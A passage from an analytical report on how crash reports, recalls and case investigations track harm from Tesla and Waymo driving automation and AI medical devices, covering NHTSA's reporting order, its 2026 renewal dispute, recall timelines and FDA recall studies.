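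Later totals come from weaker sources. An unofficial copy of a Verge article reports that the files listed 43 fatal crashes, 40 of them Tesla's, when Tesla had reported just over 2,300 crashes. Basenor's *Tesla ADAS Crash Reports Hit Record Highs*, a post on a vendor's blog, repeats Electrek editor Fred Lambert's count of 57 reported deaths by June 2026. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted four fatal crashes in July 2026, when Tesla's monthly total reached a new high of 236.

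More people probably died in reportable crashes than these counts show, because most of Tesla's reports give the severity as "unknown". A car can transmit that an air bag opened but not that a passenger died in hospital two days later, and the company isn't required to ask. Totals for serious injuries are even less reliable, since injuries get less press coverage than deaths and manufacturers are less likely to hear of them.

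The number of deaths caused by the automation, on the other hand, could be much lower. In one of the fatal crashes, in Clute, Texas, a Model 3 left the road at 104 mph with driver assistance on, and police thought the driver might have had a medical emergency. The report shows that the system was on, but not whether it was steering, whether the driver was pressing the accelerator, or whether any driver could have avoided the crash.

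Serious outcomes are rare in the file on automated driving systems. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), which used the file to predict injury severity, merged moderate injuries, serious injuries and deaths into one category because there were so few of each. Initial reports in the file can also understate injuries. According to Fortune (2026), Tesla first described a July 2025 crash, in which a robotaxi turned right into an SUV at 2 mph, as "property damage only", and later amended the report to say that someone had gone to hospital.

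### What a typical robotaxi crash looks like

In most of the crashes that Wiacek's team classified, another vehicle hit the automated one. Rear-end crashes were the largest group, at 31% of light-vehicle crashes, and the automated vehicle was in front in 97% of them. Same-direction sideswipes made up another 21%, and the other vehicle struck the automated one in 94% of them. Where the automated vehicle had no safety driver, 24% of the sideswipes happened while it was picking up a passenger. In another 191 crashes, someone reversed into the automated vehicle. With the system engaged, the automated vehicle was stationary in about 60% of all crashes.

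In about 10% of crashes (144), the automated vehicle ran into something ahead of it, usually a stationary object. Only 21 of the 144 involved a pedestrian or an animal, which the coding scheme puts in one category.

NHTSA acknowledges that automation can contribute to a crash while the vehicle is stationary. A car can cause a crash by stopping where no driver would expect it to. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in Teslas that were standing in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. In one, on Interstate 4 in Florida, a truck hit the car from behind, and troopers could not explain why the car had stopped. Both Teslas were Level 2 cars, but a robotaxi that stopped the same way would appear in Wiacek's data only as a vehicle hit by another.

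The share of light vehicles in the file with no safety driver rose from 5% in 2021 to 89% in the first half of 2025. Any change in crash types over those years therefore reflects the shift from supervised testing to driverless taxi services as well as changes in the software.

### Why Tesla's count is so large

Tesla reported more crashes than General Motors partly because it had more cars with driver assistance on the road. Teslarati noted that Tesla had about 830,000 such cars on US roads in 2022, while GM had sold about 34,000 with its Super Cruise system. If both systems had crashed equally often per car, and both manufacturers had learned of the same share of crashes, Tesla would have reported about 24 crashes for each one from GM. GM was among seven manufacturers that reported five crashes or fewer in the first ten months. Teslarati also noted that Super Cruise worked only on highways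 that GM had mapped in advance, whereas drivers could use Tesla's Autopilot on many more roads, including more complicated ones.

Data connections explain another part. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, but Ford learned of a fatal crash involving its BlueCruise system two weeks later, from a social media post. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates major crashes but does not regulate cars. In *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, it says the completeness of the Level 2 data "cannot be assured" where manufacturers have no way of learning about crashes.

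Nobody outside the companies can say how much of Tesla's 85% share of reported crashes would remain after adjusting for both factors, so the share doesn't show whether Tesla's system is more or less dangerous than the others.

### How the amendments changed what counts

NHTSA issued the Order in June 2021 and amended it in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. Through all three amendments it kept a consistent definition of a crash and made few changes to what counts as notice. The first two amendments left reports on Level 2 tow-aways in place. The third, in effect since June 16, 2025, changed which crashes companies must report and how often they must file:

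| | Before June 16, 2025 | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 car towed, but no air bag deployment, hospital visit or struck pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Company must report | No report |
| Minor damage in a crash of an automated driving system | No minimum amount | Report if damage will probably exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or crashed alone |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |
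| Fastest deadline | One day | Five days |
| Updates | At set intervals | Only when the company receives new information |
| Month without a crash | Company files an empty report | No report |

The first two changes break the time series. Even if the number of Level 2 crashes had stayed the same through the summer of 2025, the number of reports would have fallen, because companies no longer had to report crashes in which a car was only towed. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) called this the most notable change and criticized the amendment for not addressing companies that under-report.

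Tesla's reported crashes rose 73%, from 476 in the first half of 2025, almost all under the old rules, to 826 in the first half of 2026, under the new ones. The old rules would have counted at least as many crashes in 2026, so the change in criteria can't explain the increase. More driving with the system on or better detection of crashes could explain it.

For automated driving systems the break is probably larger, because the $1,000 threshold excludes many of the minor bumps from other vehicles that make up much of Wiacek's data. A robotaxi company's count could drop in July 2025 without any change in how its vehicles drive. Wiacek's series stops in June 2025, and anyone who extends it will have to remove earlier crashes that the new rules would exclude. That will be hard because the old reports often omit the estimated cost of damage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research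 organization funded by insurers, complained in its comments to NHTSA that "minor damage" in the narratives sometimes seemed to mean a scratched bumper and sometimes a broken rear windshield.

At the same time, NHTSA began sorting crashes in its charts by the system that was engaged instead of the system the vehicle was equipped with. Companies had sometimes filed Level 2 crashes as automated driving crashes, and automated driving crashes as Level 2. NHTSA says it is working with them to correct this.

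### Duplicates, redactions and missing mileage

The files list reports, and one crash can have several. A company may file an initial report and then updates, and under the old rules the vehicle's manufacturer, the software developer and the operator might each have reported the same crash. NHTSA adds an identifier to link such reports, but it can be missing or wrong when a field such as the vehicle's identification number is blank. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* therefore compared the timing, the vehicles' movements and the injuries in possible duplicates. It counted 1,477 crashes for the same four years in which Wiacek counted 1,493. The totals differ by about 1%, so careful researchers can largely remove duplicates, though each has to repeat the work.

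Redaction is harder to work around. Tesla withholds the crash narrative in 99.9% of its reports, according to Electrek, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Because Tesla also withholds the software version, outsiders can't tell Autopilot crashes from FSD crashes. Tesla has told regulators that publishing this information would cause it financial harm.

Some fields remain public, including the city, month, vehicle model, speed and time of the crash. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* compared these with local news stories about fatal crashes, converting the times to local time and checking that no other crash that month fitted. By mid-October 2026 it had matched nine fatal crashes that the press had covered as ordinary accidents. For example, when a car killed a motorcyclist at an intersection in Moraine, Ohio, every news outlet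 called the car "a sedan", but the matching report described a Tesla Model X with driver assistance engaged. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more matches in November.

Electrek's commentary on Tesla is harsh, but its matches are based on public records that anyone can check. The matches also suggest that police and press accounts reveal little about automation. Without the Order, nobody outside Tesla and the families would have had reason to connect these deaths with driver assistance. Because the narratives are withheld, readers can tell that the system was on but learn almost nothing about what it did.

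The third gap is missing mileage data. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Electrek concedes that Tesla crashes per mile may be falling even as the total number of crashes reaches record highs.

### The 2026 dispute over the Order

Federal law requires an agency to ask for comments before it can keep collecting information from companies, so in March 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the Order for three years. Most of the 14 comments it received supported renewal, and many asked for changes.

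The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) asked NHTSA to make the data usable for researchers by requiring monthly mileage by location, keeping one up-to-date record per crash and stopping companies from redacting entire narratives. It also asked for the level of automation in use immediately before impact, because the 30-second rule includes crashes in which a human was driving by the time of impact. In its own study of robotaxi crash rates, the institute had to discard a quarter of the unique records it examined.

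Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, was more concerned about crashes that go unreported because the manufacturer collects no crash data. Consumer Reports (2026) proposed requiring any manufacturer that is technically able to monitor its cars to find and report their crashes. This would remove the advantage that the present rule gives to companies that collect less data. Consumer Reports also argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential.

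The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the car industry's main trade group, asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 driver assistance from the Order. It pointed out that about half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year offered such a system, so an order written for a new technology would soon cover most new cars. The group also considered 3,704 reports a year an underestimate. It thought the number of reports was a poor measure of the burden anyway, because manufacturers have to check every crash they hear about to see whether it qualifies. From 2018 to 2022, manufacturers submitted an average of about 18,000 claims and notices of deaths, injuries and property damage a year under an older early-warning rule.

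The Alliance argued that those submissions, together with complaints from car owners, would give NHTSA enough information about Level 2 systems. This seems doubtful, because the group itself says that not all of the 18,000 involve cars with driver assistance, and owners may not know or say that the system was on. Like the FDA, NHTSA would have to search a large database for the records that concern AI.

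The Alliance also wanted to shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, in line with a United Nations regulation on driver assistance. A shorter window would exclude some crashes in which the automation had nothing to do with the outcome. It would also exclude cases in which the system created a dangerous situation, the driver took over, and the car crashed six seconds later.

In its May 2026 reply, NHTSA kept the Order as it was. It repeated that the Order is an early-warning tool, not a scorecard, and said that collecting total mileage would increase the burden on companies. It kept Level 2 reporting because those reports had informed many investigations. It kept the 30-second window partly because changing it would make trends harder to compare with earlier years, a problem that its third amendment had already created. On redaction, NHTSA said that the law prevents it from releasing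 confidential business information, but that it would keep reviewing companies' confidentiality claims and consider better ways to publish the data.

Two senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, rejected this answer three weeks later. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they wrote that NHTSA's accurate description of the Order's limits confirmed the problem, which is that companies advertise their safety with statistics the regulator can't check. Tesla, for example, counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact. The senators asked for mileage, fleet sizes and reports on incidents without a crash, such as robotaxis blocking emergency vehicles. NHTSA had already turned down mandatory reports of near misses as too burdensome.

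NHTSA's argument works for defects that a reader can recognize in a few reports, such as a car that repeatedly changes lanes into other vehicles. It is weaker for a system that gradually becomes more dangerous while its use is growing. Tesla's crashes rose by 73% in a year, and without mileage the agency can't tell from the reports whether the system became more dangerous or was only used more. The agency can ask Tesla for the mileage, but it needs a reason to do so first.

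### Investigations that followed reported crashes

NHTSA does not list the investigations that Order reports helped to open, and it also draws on complaints, police reports and the news. The link between Order reports and an investigation is easiest to infer for Avride, a developer of automated driving systems. *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, an entry in the incident database The Machine Record, describes how the agency identified 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin and opened an investigation on May 6, 2026. Avride's vehicles had changed lanes into the path of others, failed to slow for stopped traffic and hit objects that partly blocked the lane.

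A safety monitor sat behind the wheel in all 16 crashes, and only one crash caused an injury, which was minor and needed no hospital treatment. Crashes this mild seldom make the news, and the Order requires companies to report many of them, so Avride's reports were very likely the main source. About 15 weeks after the investigation began, Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles. The company said its incidents had become steadily less frequent relative to mileage, a figure that the Order's files do not include.

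Two investigations of Tesla also fit the pattern, though less clearly. One, opened in 2024 after crashes with FSD in use, concerns how the system performs in poor visibility. In spring 2026 NHTSA raised it to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall, and it now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to Fortune (2026). The other concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. Collision Repair Mag reported that NHTSA had identified more than fifty incidents, including collisions, in which the system seemed to be active. Some of those incidents involved no collision, so not all of them can have come from crash reports under the Order.

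Together with NHTSA's statement, these cases make it likely that the Order prompts investigations. They don't show how often it fails to do so, because a count of successful investigations leaves out defects whose reports nobody followed up and defects that produced no reports.

### The plan to make the Order permanent

The duty to report under the current Order lasts three years from April 24, 2025, the day NHTSA issued the third amendment, so it lapses in April 2028 unless the agency extends or replaces it. NHTSA plans to replace it with a regulation, which would be harder for a later administration to withdraw. The Alliance had asked that any reporting system this large go through formal rulemaking.

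The plan was at an early stage when NHTSA described it in May 2026. The rulemaking had an official identifier, RIN 2127-AM63, but the agency still wrote "if a proposed rule is published". A proposed rule would let the public comment again on mileage, redaction and Level 2 reporting, issues that NHTSA had declined to reopen in the renewal. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was also developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. Those requirements would not replace the duty to report crashes.

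## Recall records for medical devices and vehicles

A recall means that someone has decided a product needs fixing, whereas a device report or crash report can enter a database before anyone has decided whether the product was at fault. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* that the legal test for a device recall is whether the FDA considers the product to be in violation of the law and would take legal action over the violation. The manufacturer usually starts the recall. It also names the cause, and the FDA checks its reasoning. Vehicle manufacturers sometimes file a recall only after months of questions from NHTSA.

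### Harm without a defect, and defects without a recall

People can be hurt by a product that nobody has found to be defective. On January 23, 2026, a robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, struck a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation but did not identify a defect in its opening document, and the injury will appear in the recall records only if the investigation leads to a recall. Similarly, when people trusted a "normal" reading from a heart monitor during a heart attack, the manufacturer classed those events as user error.

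Companies can also change a product's behavior without a recall. In 2022 NHTSA began investigating 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking, and it closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla had released a software update for the problem in early 2022. TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026), a Chinese news brief, lists 300 reports when the investigation opened, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The update probably helped, though some owners may have stopped complaining. Someone who looked only at recalls would not learn of the 300 reports.

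A software fix may become a recall only if a regulator asks about it. In late 2025, after a Texas school district documented 19 cases of Waymo robotaxis passing stopped school buses, Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had a software fix and planned to file a recall for it. Waymo then filed one. Medical software companies also release updates regularly, and no study has counted how many of those updates removed a dangerous fault without a recall.

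### How many AI devices manufacturers have recalled

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), a letter in JAMA Health Forum, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found recalls for 60 of them (6.3%). It counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate "recall event", which gave 182 events for those 60 devices. A single fault in software that runs on four scanner models could therefore count as four events.

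Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to a delay or loss of function. A measurement error can come from a faulty sensor as well as from the AI. Chen and colleagues examined the root causes of 162 recalls of AI devices. Software design was the cause in 42% of them, compared with 7% for other devices cleared through the 510(k) route. In another 23%, the company was still investigating. The FDA has no separate category for flaws in a trained model, so "software design" covers both those and ordinary programming bugs.

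The most widely quoted result from Lee and colleagues is that 43% of recalls came within a year of authorization, about double the rate for 510(k) devices generally. This is a share of recall events, and only about 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year. The 43% is also partly due to timing, because the study ended before a device authorized in 2023 could have a recall in its fifth year.

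The early concentration of recalls does seem to be real, however. The letter also gives estimates that account for how long each device had been on the market. By these estimates, 6.5% of devices had a recall within three years and 8.2% within five. That works out at 3.4% of devices in the first year, about 1.6% a year over the next two, and under 1% a year after that. The comparison with other 510(k) devices is less reliable, because AI devices are newer on average and have had less time for late recalls.

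These rates are low compared with those for the riskiest devices. According to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, more than a third of high-risk therapeutic devices approved over a decade had serious recalls. Nearly all AI devices fall into lower-risk categories, so the gap is weak evidence about AI.

### Recalls and missing clinical studies

Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for medical specialty, period of clearance and type of manufacturer. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told the trade news site Healthcare Dive that the lack of required clinical studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". Dai suggested that the FDA could revoke a clearance after five years if nobody had published evidence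 that the device works.

The letter's other results suggest a different explanation. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events, and their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But large public companies also make many of the scanners and laboratory machines on the FDA's list, and these have far more parts that can fail than a program that only reads images. The letter did not adjust for whether a device included hardware.

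Ren and colleagues did adjust for it. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of their 903 devices (4.8%), and the median time from authorization to recall was 458 days. The raw figures are similar to those in the letter. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study, 2.6% of devices with one, and 7.2% of devices whose documents had no information on whether one was done.

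The researchers then fitted a survival model, which estimates how quickly devices get recalled as well as how many do. The model accounts for how long each device has been on sale, so two months without a recall counts as weaker evidence of safety than ten years without one. Its main output is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means that, at any given age, a device with some feature is twice as likely to be recalled as an otherwise similar device without it, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

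With only 43 recalls and more than 30 features to test, some features would look important by chance. Ren and colleagues therefore assumed in their model that most features matter little, which pulls weak estimates towards a ratio of 1 and changes strong ones little. If the model is right, the true ratio has a 95% probability of being within the 95% credible interval.

| Feature | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval | Includes no effect? |
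|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software, compared with software alone | 4.45 | 1.92–10.66 | No |
| European field safety notice only, compared with no notice or MAUDE report | 4.28 | 1.01–13.10 | No, but only just |
| Usage problem on record | 3.33 | 0.97–10.71 | Yes |
| Problem on record with too little information to classify | 3.09 | 0.90–12.87 | Yes |
| Both a European notice and a MAUDE report, compared with neither | 2.77 | 0.87–14.28 | Yes |
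| Documents silent on clinical study, compared with having one | 1.39 | 0.84–3.52 | Yes |

Ren and colleagues used a loose standard, highlighting any feature with at least an 80% probability of raising or lowering the risk. They named several other features, including radiology devices (1.52) and devices that don't qualify for outside review (1.67), but their intervals all include 1 too.

The paper presents missing information about clinical studies as one of the most significant factors, but its own uncertainty interval does not support so strong a claim. The model's predictions are a better guide for devices known to have had no study. For a typical radiology machine with no safety reports, the predicted chance of recall within a year is 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the intervals are wide and overlap heavily. The raw recall rates differed threefold, while these predictions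 differ by only about a third. Some of that reduction comes from the model's design, which pulls estimated effects toward zero, but much of it probably comes from accounting for hardware. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined hardware and software and only 2.1% of the stand-alone software.

The link between missing clinical studies and recalls is plausible but not well established. Untested software may fail more often, or scanners may tend to be both cleared without a clinical study and recalled for reasons unrelated to AI.

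### Why the two studies disagree on the number of recalls

Lee and colleagues counted 60 recalled devices, and Ren and colleagues counted 43. Lee and colleagues covered 47 more devices, but at a recall rate of 5% or 6%, those would add only two or three recalled devices. They also searched the recall database in November 2024, while Ren and colleagues stopped at the end of August, and the extra months might add a few more.

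The rest of the gap probably comes from how each team identified recalls. Lee and colleagues matched every device to the recall database themselves. Ren and colleagues reused data from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), which collected recall details and dozens of other facts about each device from the FDA's website. Windecker and colleagues also divided devices into "recalled" and "available for clinical use", although a device can stay in use after a recall that only corrects it. If they missed some recalls of this kind, their count would be too low, but the paper doesn't describe its matching in enough detail to tell.

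### Do reports come before recalls?

If adverse event reports work as a warning system, most recalled devices should have had reports before the recall. Ren and colleagues give the numbers needed for a first look:

| Record found by August 2024 | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE report and European notice | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notice only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE report only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
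| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Devices with a MAUDE report were about eight times as likely to be recalled as those without one (27% versus 3.4%). But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had neither a report nor a notice, which would mean at least half of the recalls happened without any earlier public sign of trouble.

That is possible because a manufacturer can find a fault in its own testing, or through complaints that did not meet the criteria for reporting. But Ren and colleagues searched by name, which could easily miss a report filed under an abbreviated product name or under the name of a company that has since been bought, so some of the 22 may have had a report.

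The 21 recalled devices that did have a record aren't proof of early warning either. Ren and colleagues recorded whether a device had *ever* had a report by August 2024, not whether the report came before the recall, and a recall can lead to a surge of reports. Their statement that usage problems "most often triggered recalls" also goes too far. Twelve recalled devices had a usage problem on record, but the study didn't look at what prompted each recall. Testing whether reports gave early warning would require comparing the date of each device's first report with the date of its recall.

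The timing problem is worse for European field safety notices. EU rules require manufacturers to issue one when they take corrective action, so a notice can announce the same fault that led to the American recall. This would explain the high hazard ratio for devices with a notice, and it would make the notice useless as a predictor.

Notices are still a valuable record, partly because Europe publishes so little else. They describe anything from a labeling error to a malfunctioning algorithm. Counting them takes work, since one notice may appear on many regulators' websites. Ren and colleagues started with 909 matches, cut them to 686 by dropping those about accessories and other unrelated products, and then to 179 by removing duplicates. Two researchers then independently classified each notice and mostly agreed.

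### Tesla's Autopilot recall

On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, every car in the United States that had any version of Autopilot, its Level 2 driver assistance. The recall covered Models S, X, 3 and Y built from October 2012 onwards, according to Popular Science's *Tesla’s latest Autopilot recall update affects nearly every vehicle in the US* (2023). The stated defect, according to Tesla's filing as quoted by NHTSA, was that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

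The first fatal Autopilot crash was in 2016, when a Tesla Model S drove under a truck crossing its path in Florida. NHTSA investigated and closed the case without seeking a recall (AgriNews, 2023). The agency opened a second investigation on August 13, 2021, after Teslas had repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles, and its analysis of hundreds of crashes led to the recall 28 months later.

The remedy was a software update that added more warnings for inattentive drivers and suspended those who kept ignoring them from using Autosteer, the steering feature. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the cars had received the update by January 2026. This figure shows only that the software is installed, not whether drivers pay more attention. It would be an excellent result for an ordinary recall, such as one for a faulty air bag, but this recall was about driver behavior.

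NHTSA soon doubted that the update was enough. It closed the investigation on April 25, 2024 (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024), and at about the same time opened a recall query, which is an investigation into whether a recall's remedy works. According to Auto Dealer Today's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024), the agency opened the query because cars with the update had crashed, drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it, and Tesla had later released related updates outside the recall.

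By May 2024 NHTSA knew of at least 20 crashes of updated cars, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). With two million cars on the road, some crashes would have happened even if the remedy had worked well, and without mileage data nobody can tell whether the crash rate fell. NHTSA's test is better evidence. Its staff covered the camera in an updated car and could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion.

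### Waymo's recalls

Waymo has filed at least six software recalls since May 2025. Unlike Tesla, it owns its whole fleet, so it can update or restrict every vehicle without waiting for owners. Its filings also give unusually exact dates.

The first of the six concerned collisions with gates and chains across the road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 such collisions, seven that NHTSA had asked about and nine that Waymo added. The earliest was on December 4, 2022. Nobody was hurt. Waymo released improved software in November 2024 and had installed it on every vehicle by December 26. It did not file the recall, which covered 1,212 vehicles, until May 2025, so the recall date does not show when the danger began or ended.

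Waymo's school bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles. A software version that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September 2025 changed how the system predicted what others on the road would do. As a result, a robotaxi that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to September 22 and the fix to November 5–17. There were 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

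The fix did not end the problem. The NTSB is investigating incidents with school buses in Austin in January 2026, and in November NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the fix was complete. That share is a poor measure of the fix, because it compares almost a year after the fix with about two months before it. Even if the fix had cut the rate of incidents by 80%, about half of them could still have happened afterwards. To judge how much the fix helped, NHTSA would need the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus.

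Two recalls in spring 2026 covered nearly all of Waymo's fleet. On April 20 an empty robotaxi detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that the company responded the same day by restricting driving in places at risk of flooding, and decided on a recall four days later while it was still developing a permanent fix. The other recall was for robotaxis driving into freeway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software in the second half of June and began returning to freeways on June 25.

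By autumn, Waymo's robotaxis were entering closed freeway lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight cases between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none involving a collision. California's motor vehicle department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and banned them. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed a new recall for 4,488 vehicles, without a permanent fix.

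Waymo filed the sixth recall on the same day. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a robotaxi obeyed a police officer's directions and then lost sight of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this recall two weeks before filing.

### From the first known event to a remedy

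| Recall | First known event | First remedy | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: Autopilot misuse | Fatal crash, 2016 | Update from December 2023 | About 7½ years |
| Waymo: gates and chains | Collision, December 4, 2022 | Update, November 7 to December 26, 2024 | 23 to 25 months |
| Waymo: school buses | Passed a bus, September 22, 2025 | Update, November 5 to 17, 2025 | 6 to 8 weeks |
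| Waymo: construction zones | Entered a zone, April 11, 2026 | Update, June 16 to 29, 2026 | 9 to 11 weeks |
| Waymo: flooded roads | Entered water, April 20, 2026 | Driving restrictions, same day | Under a day |
| Waymo: closed freeway lanes | Entered a lane, October 1, 2026 | No freeway driving, mid-November 2026 | About 7 weeks |

The Tesla figure depends on the starting date. In the 2016 crash, neither the driver nor the car responded to a truck, and it took years of further crashes to establish a pattern of inattentive drivers. Counting from the second investigation gives 28 months, about as long as Waymo took in the case involving gates and chains.

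Waymo's later remedies came in weeks rather than years, and mostly before anyone had been hurt. The company could see the incidents in its own data, and passing a school bus is clearly wrong whether or not a child is in the road. With Autopilot, Tesla and NHTSA had to settle whether a driver's inattention counted as a defect in the car. But a quick remedy may not last. NHTSA is now questioning the school bus fix, and the robotaxis were back in closed lanes about three months after the June update.

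No comparable figure exists for AI medical devices. The 458 days in Ren and colleagues' study run from authorization to recall, not from the first injury. A fault can also remain after a recall. When Lee and colleagues finished their search, 108 of the 182 recall events were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

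## Case investigations: did the AI cause the harm?

A report or a recall rarely shows whether AI hurt a particular person. Someone has to investigate the case and establish that the product was in use, that it contributed to the harm, and that its AI was the part that contributed. Babic and colleagues similarly distinguish between patients dying while using a device, because of the device, and because of its AI.

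It can be hard to establish even whether the AI was in use, and a driver's statement can mislead. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph, broke through the wall of a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. According to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), the NTSB concluded that he had overridden it by pushing the accelerator all the way down.

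An investigation can also wrongly rule out the AI. TweakTown's *Damning report claims Tesla shuts off Autopilot right before a crash* quotes an NHTSA analysis of 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. Checking only whether Autopilot was on at impact would have ruled it out, although it had been steering until there was almost no time left to react. NHTSA's 30-second window and Tesla's five-second window both include such crashes.

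| What an investigator needs to know | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Was the product in use? | Device or vehicle logs, operating-room notes |
| Did it contribute to the harm? | Video, medical records, expert reconstruction, a car's event data recorder (which stores speed, braking and steering around a crash) |
| Was the AI the part that contributed? | Logs of what the software detected and displayed, the software version, a rerun of the same case on different software, internal company documents |

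The manufacturer usually holds the evidence about the AI. Outsiders may get it only if a regulator demands it or a lawsuit reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant records. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a case in which neither has happened so far. A Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 and killed Phillip Eastman. Tesla's filing shows that driver assistance was engaged, but the details are redacted, so the public can't tell whether the system steered the car across the median.

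Investigators rarely examine individual crashes closely. According to the Associated Press, NHTSA's records list 46 special investigations of crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in the past decade, and more than a dozen of those crashes were fatal.

### The TruDi navigation system

Surgeons use the TruDi Navigation System to see where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. It had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. Until then, the FDA had received eight reports about the system, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Reuters found that by November 2025 the agency had received at least 100 more, which together described injuries to at least ten people.

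Most of the injuries allegedly happened after the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Another patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Reports rose from eight in three years (2.7 a year) to 100 in four years (25 a year), a 9.4-fold increase in the annual rate. Chance can't explain a change that large. If the reports were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 4.6 to 22. The annual rate of injuries rose about 7.5-fold, but because there was only one injury in the earlier period, the interval extends almost to no change.

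Something did increase, then, but it need not have been the danger. By the identity from the start of this subject (reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting fraction), three factors have to multiply to 9.4. Nobody has published how many operations used TruDi each year. A new product normally starts with few users, though. If the number of operations had grown steadily from zero at launch, the yearly average in the four years with AI would be 3.3 times the average in the three years before it. The table shows how much more often something would have had to go wrong per operation under different assumptions:

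| Growth in use | Growth in reporting fraction | Remaining increase in problems per operation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9.4-fold |
| 3.3-fold | None | 2.8-fold |
| 3.3-fold | 2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 4.7-fold | 2-fold | None |

The reporting fraction could plausibly have doubled. An allegation in a lawsuit counts as a complaint, so lawsuits can lead to device reports. Integra LifeSciences bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, and a new owner may handle complaints differently. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about the same incident. The Reuters article can't have inflated the count, because it came out in February 2026, after the period it covered.

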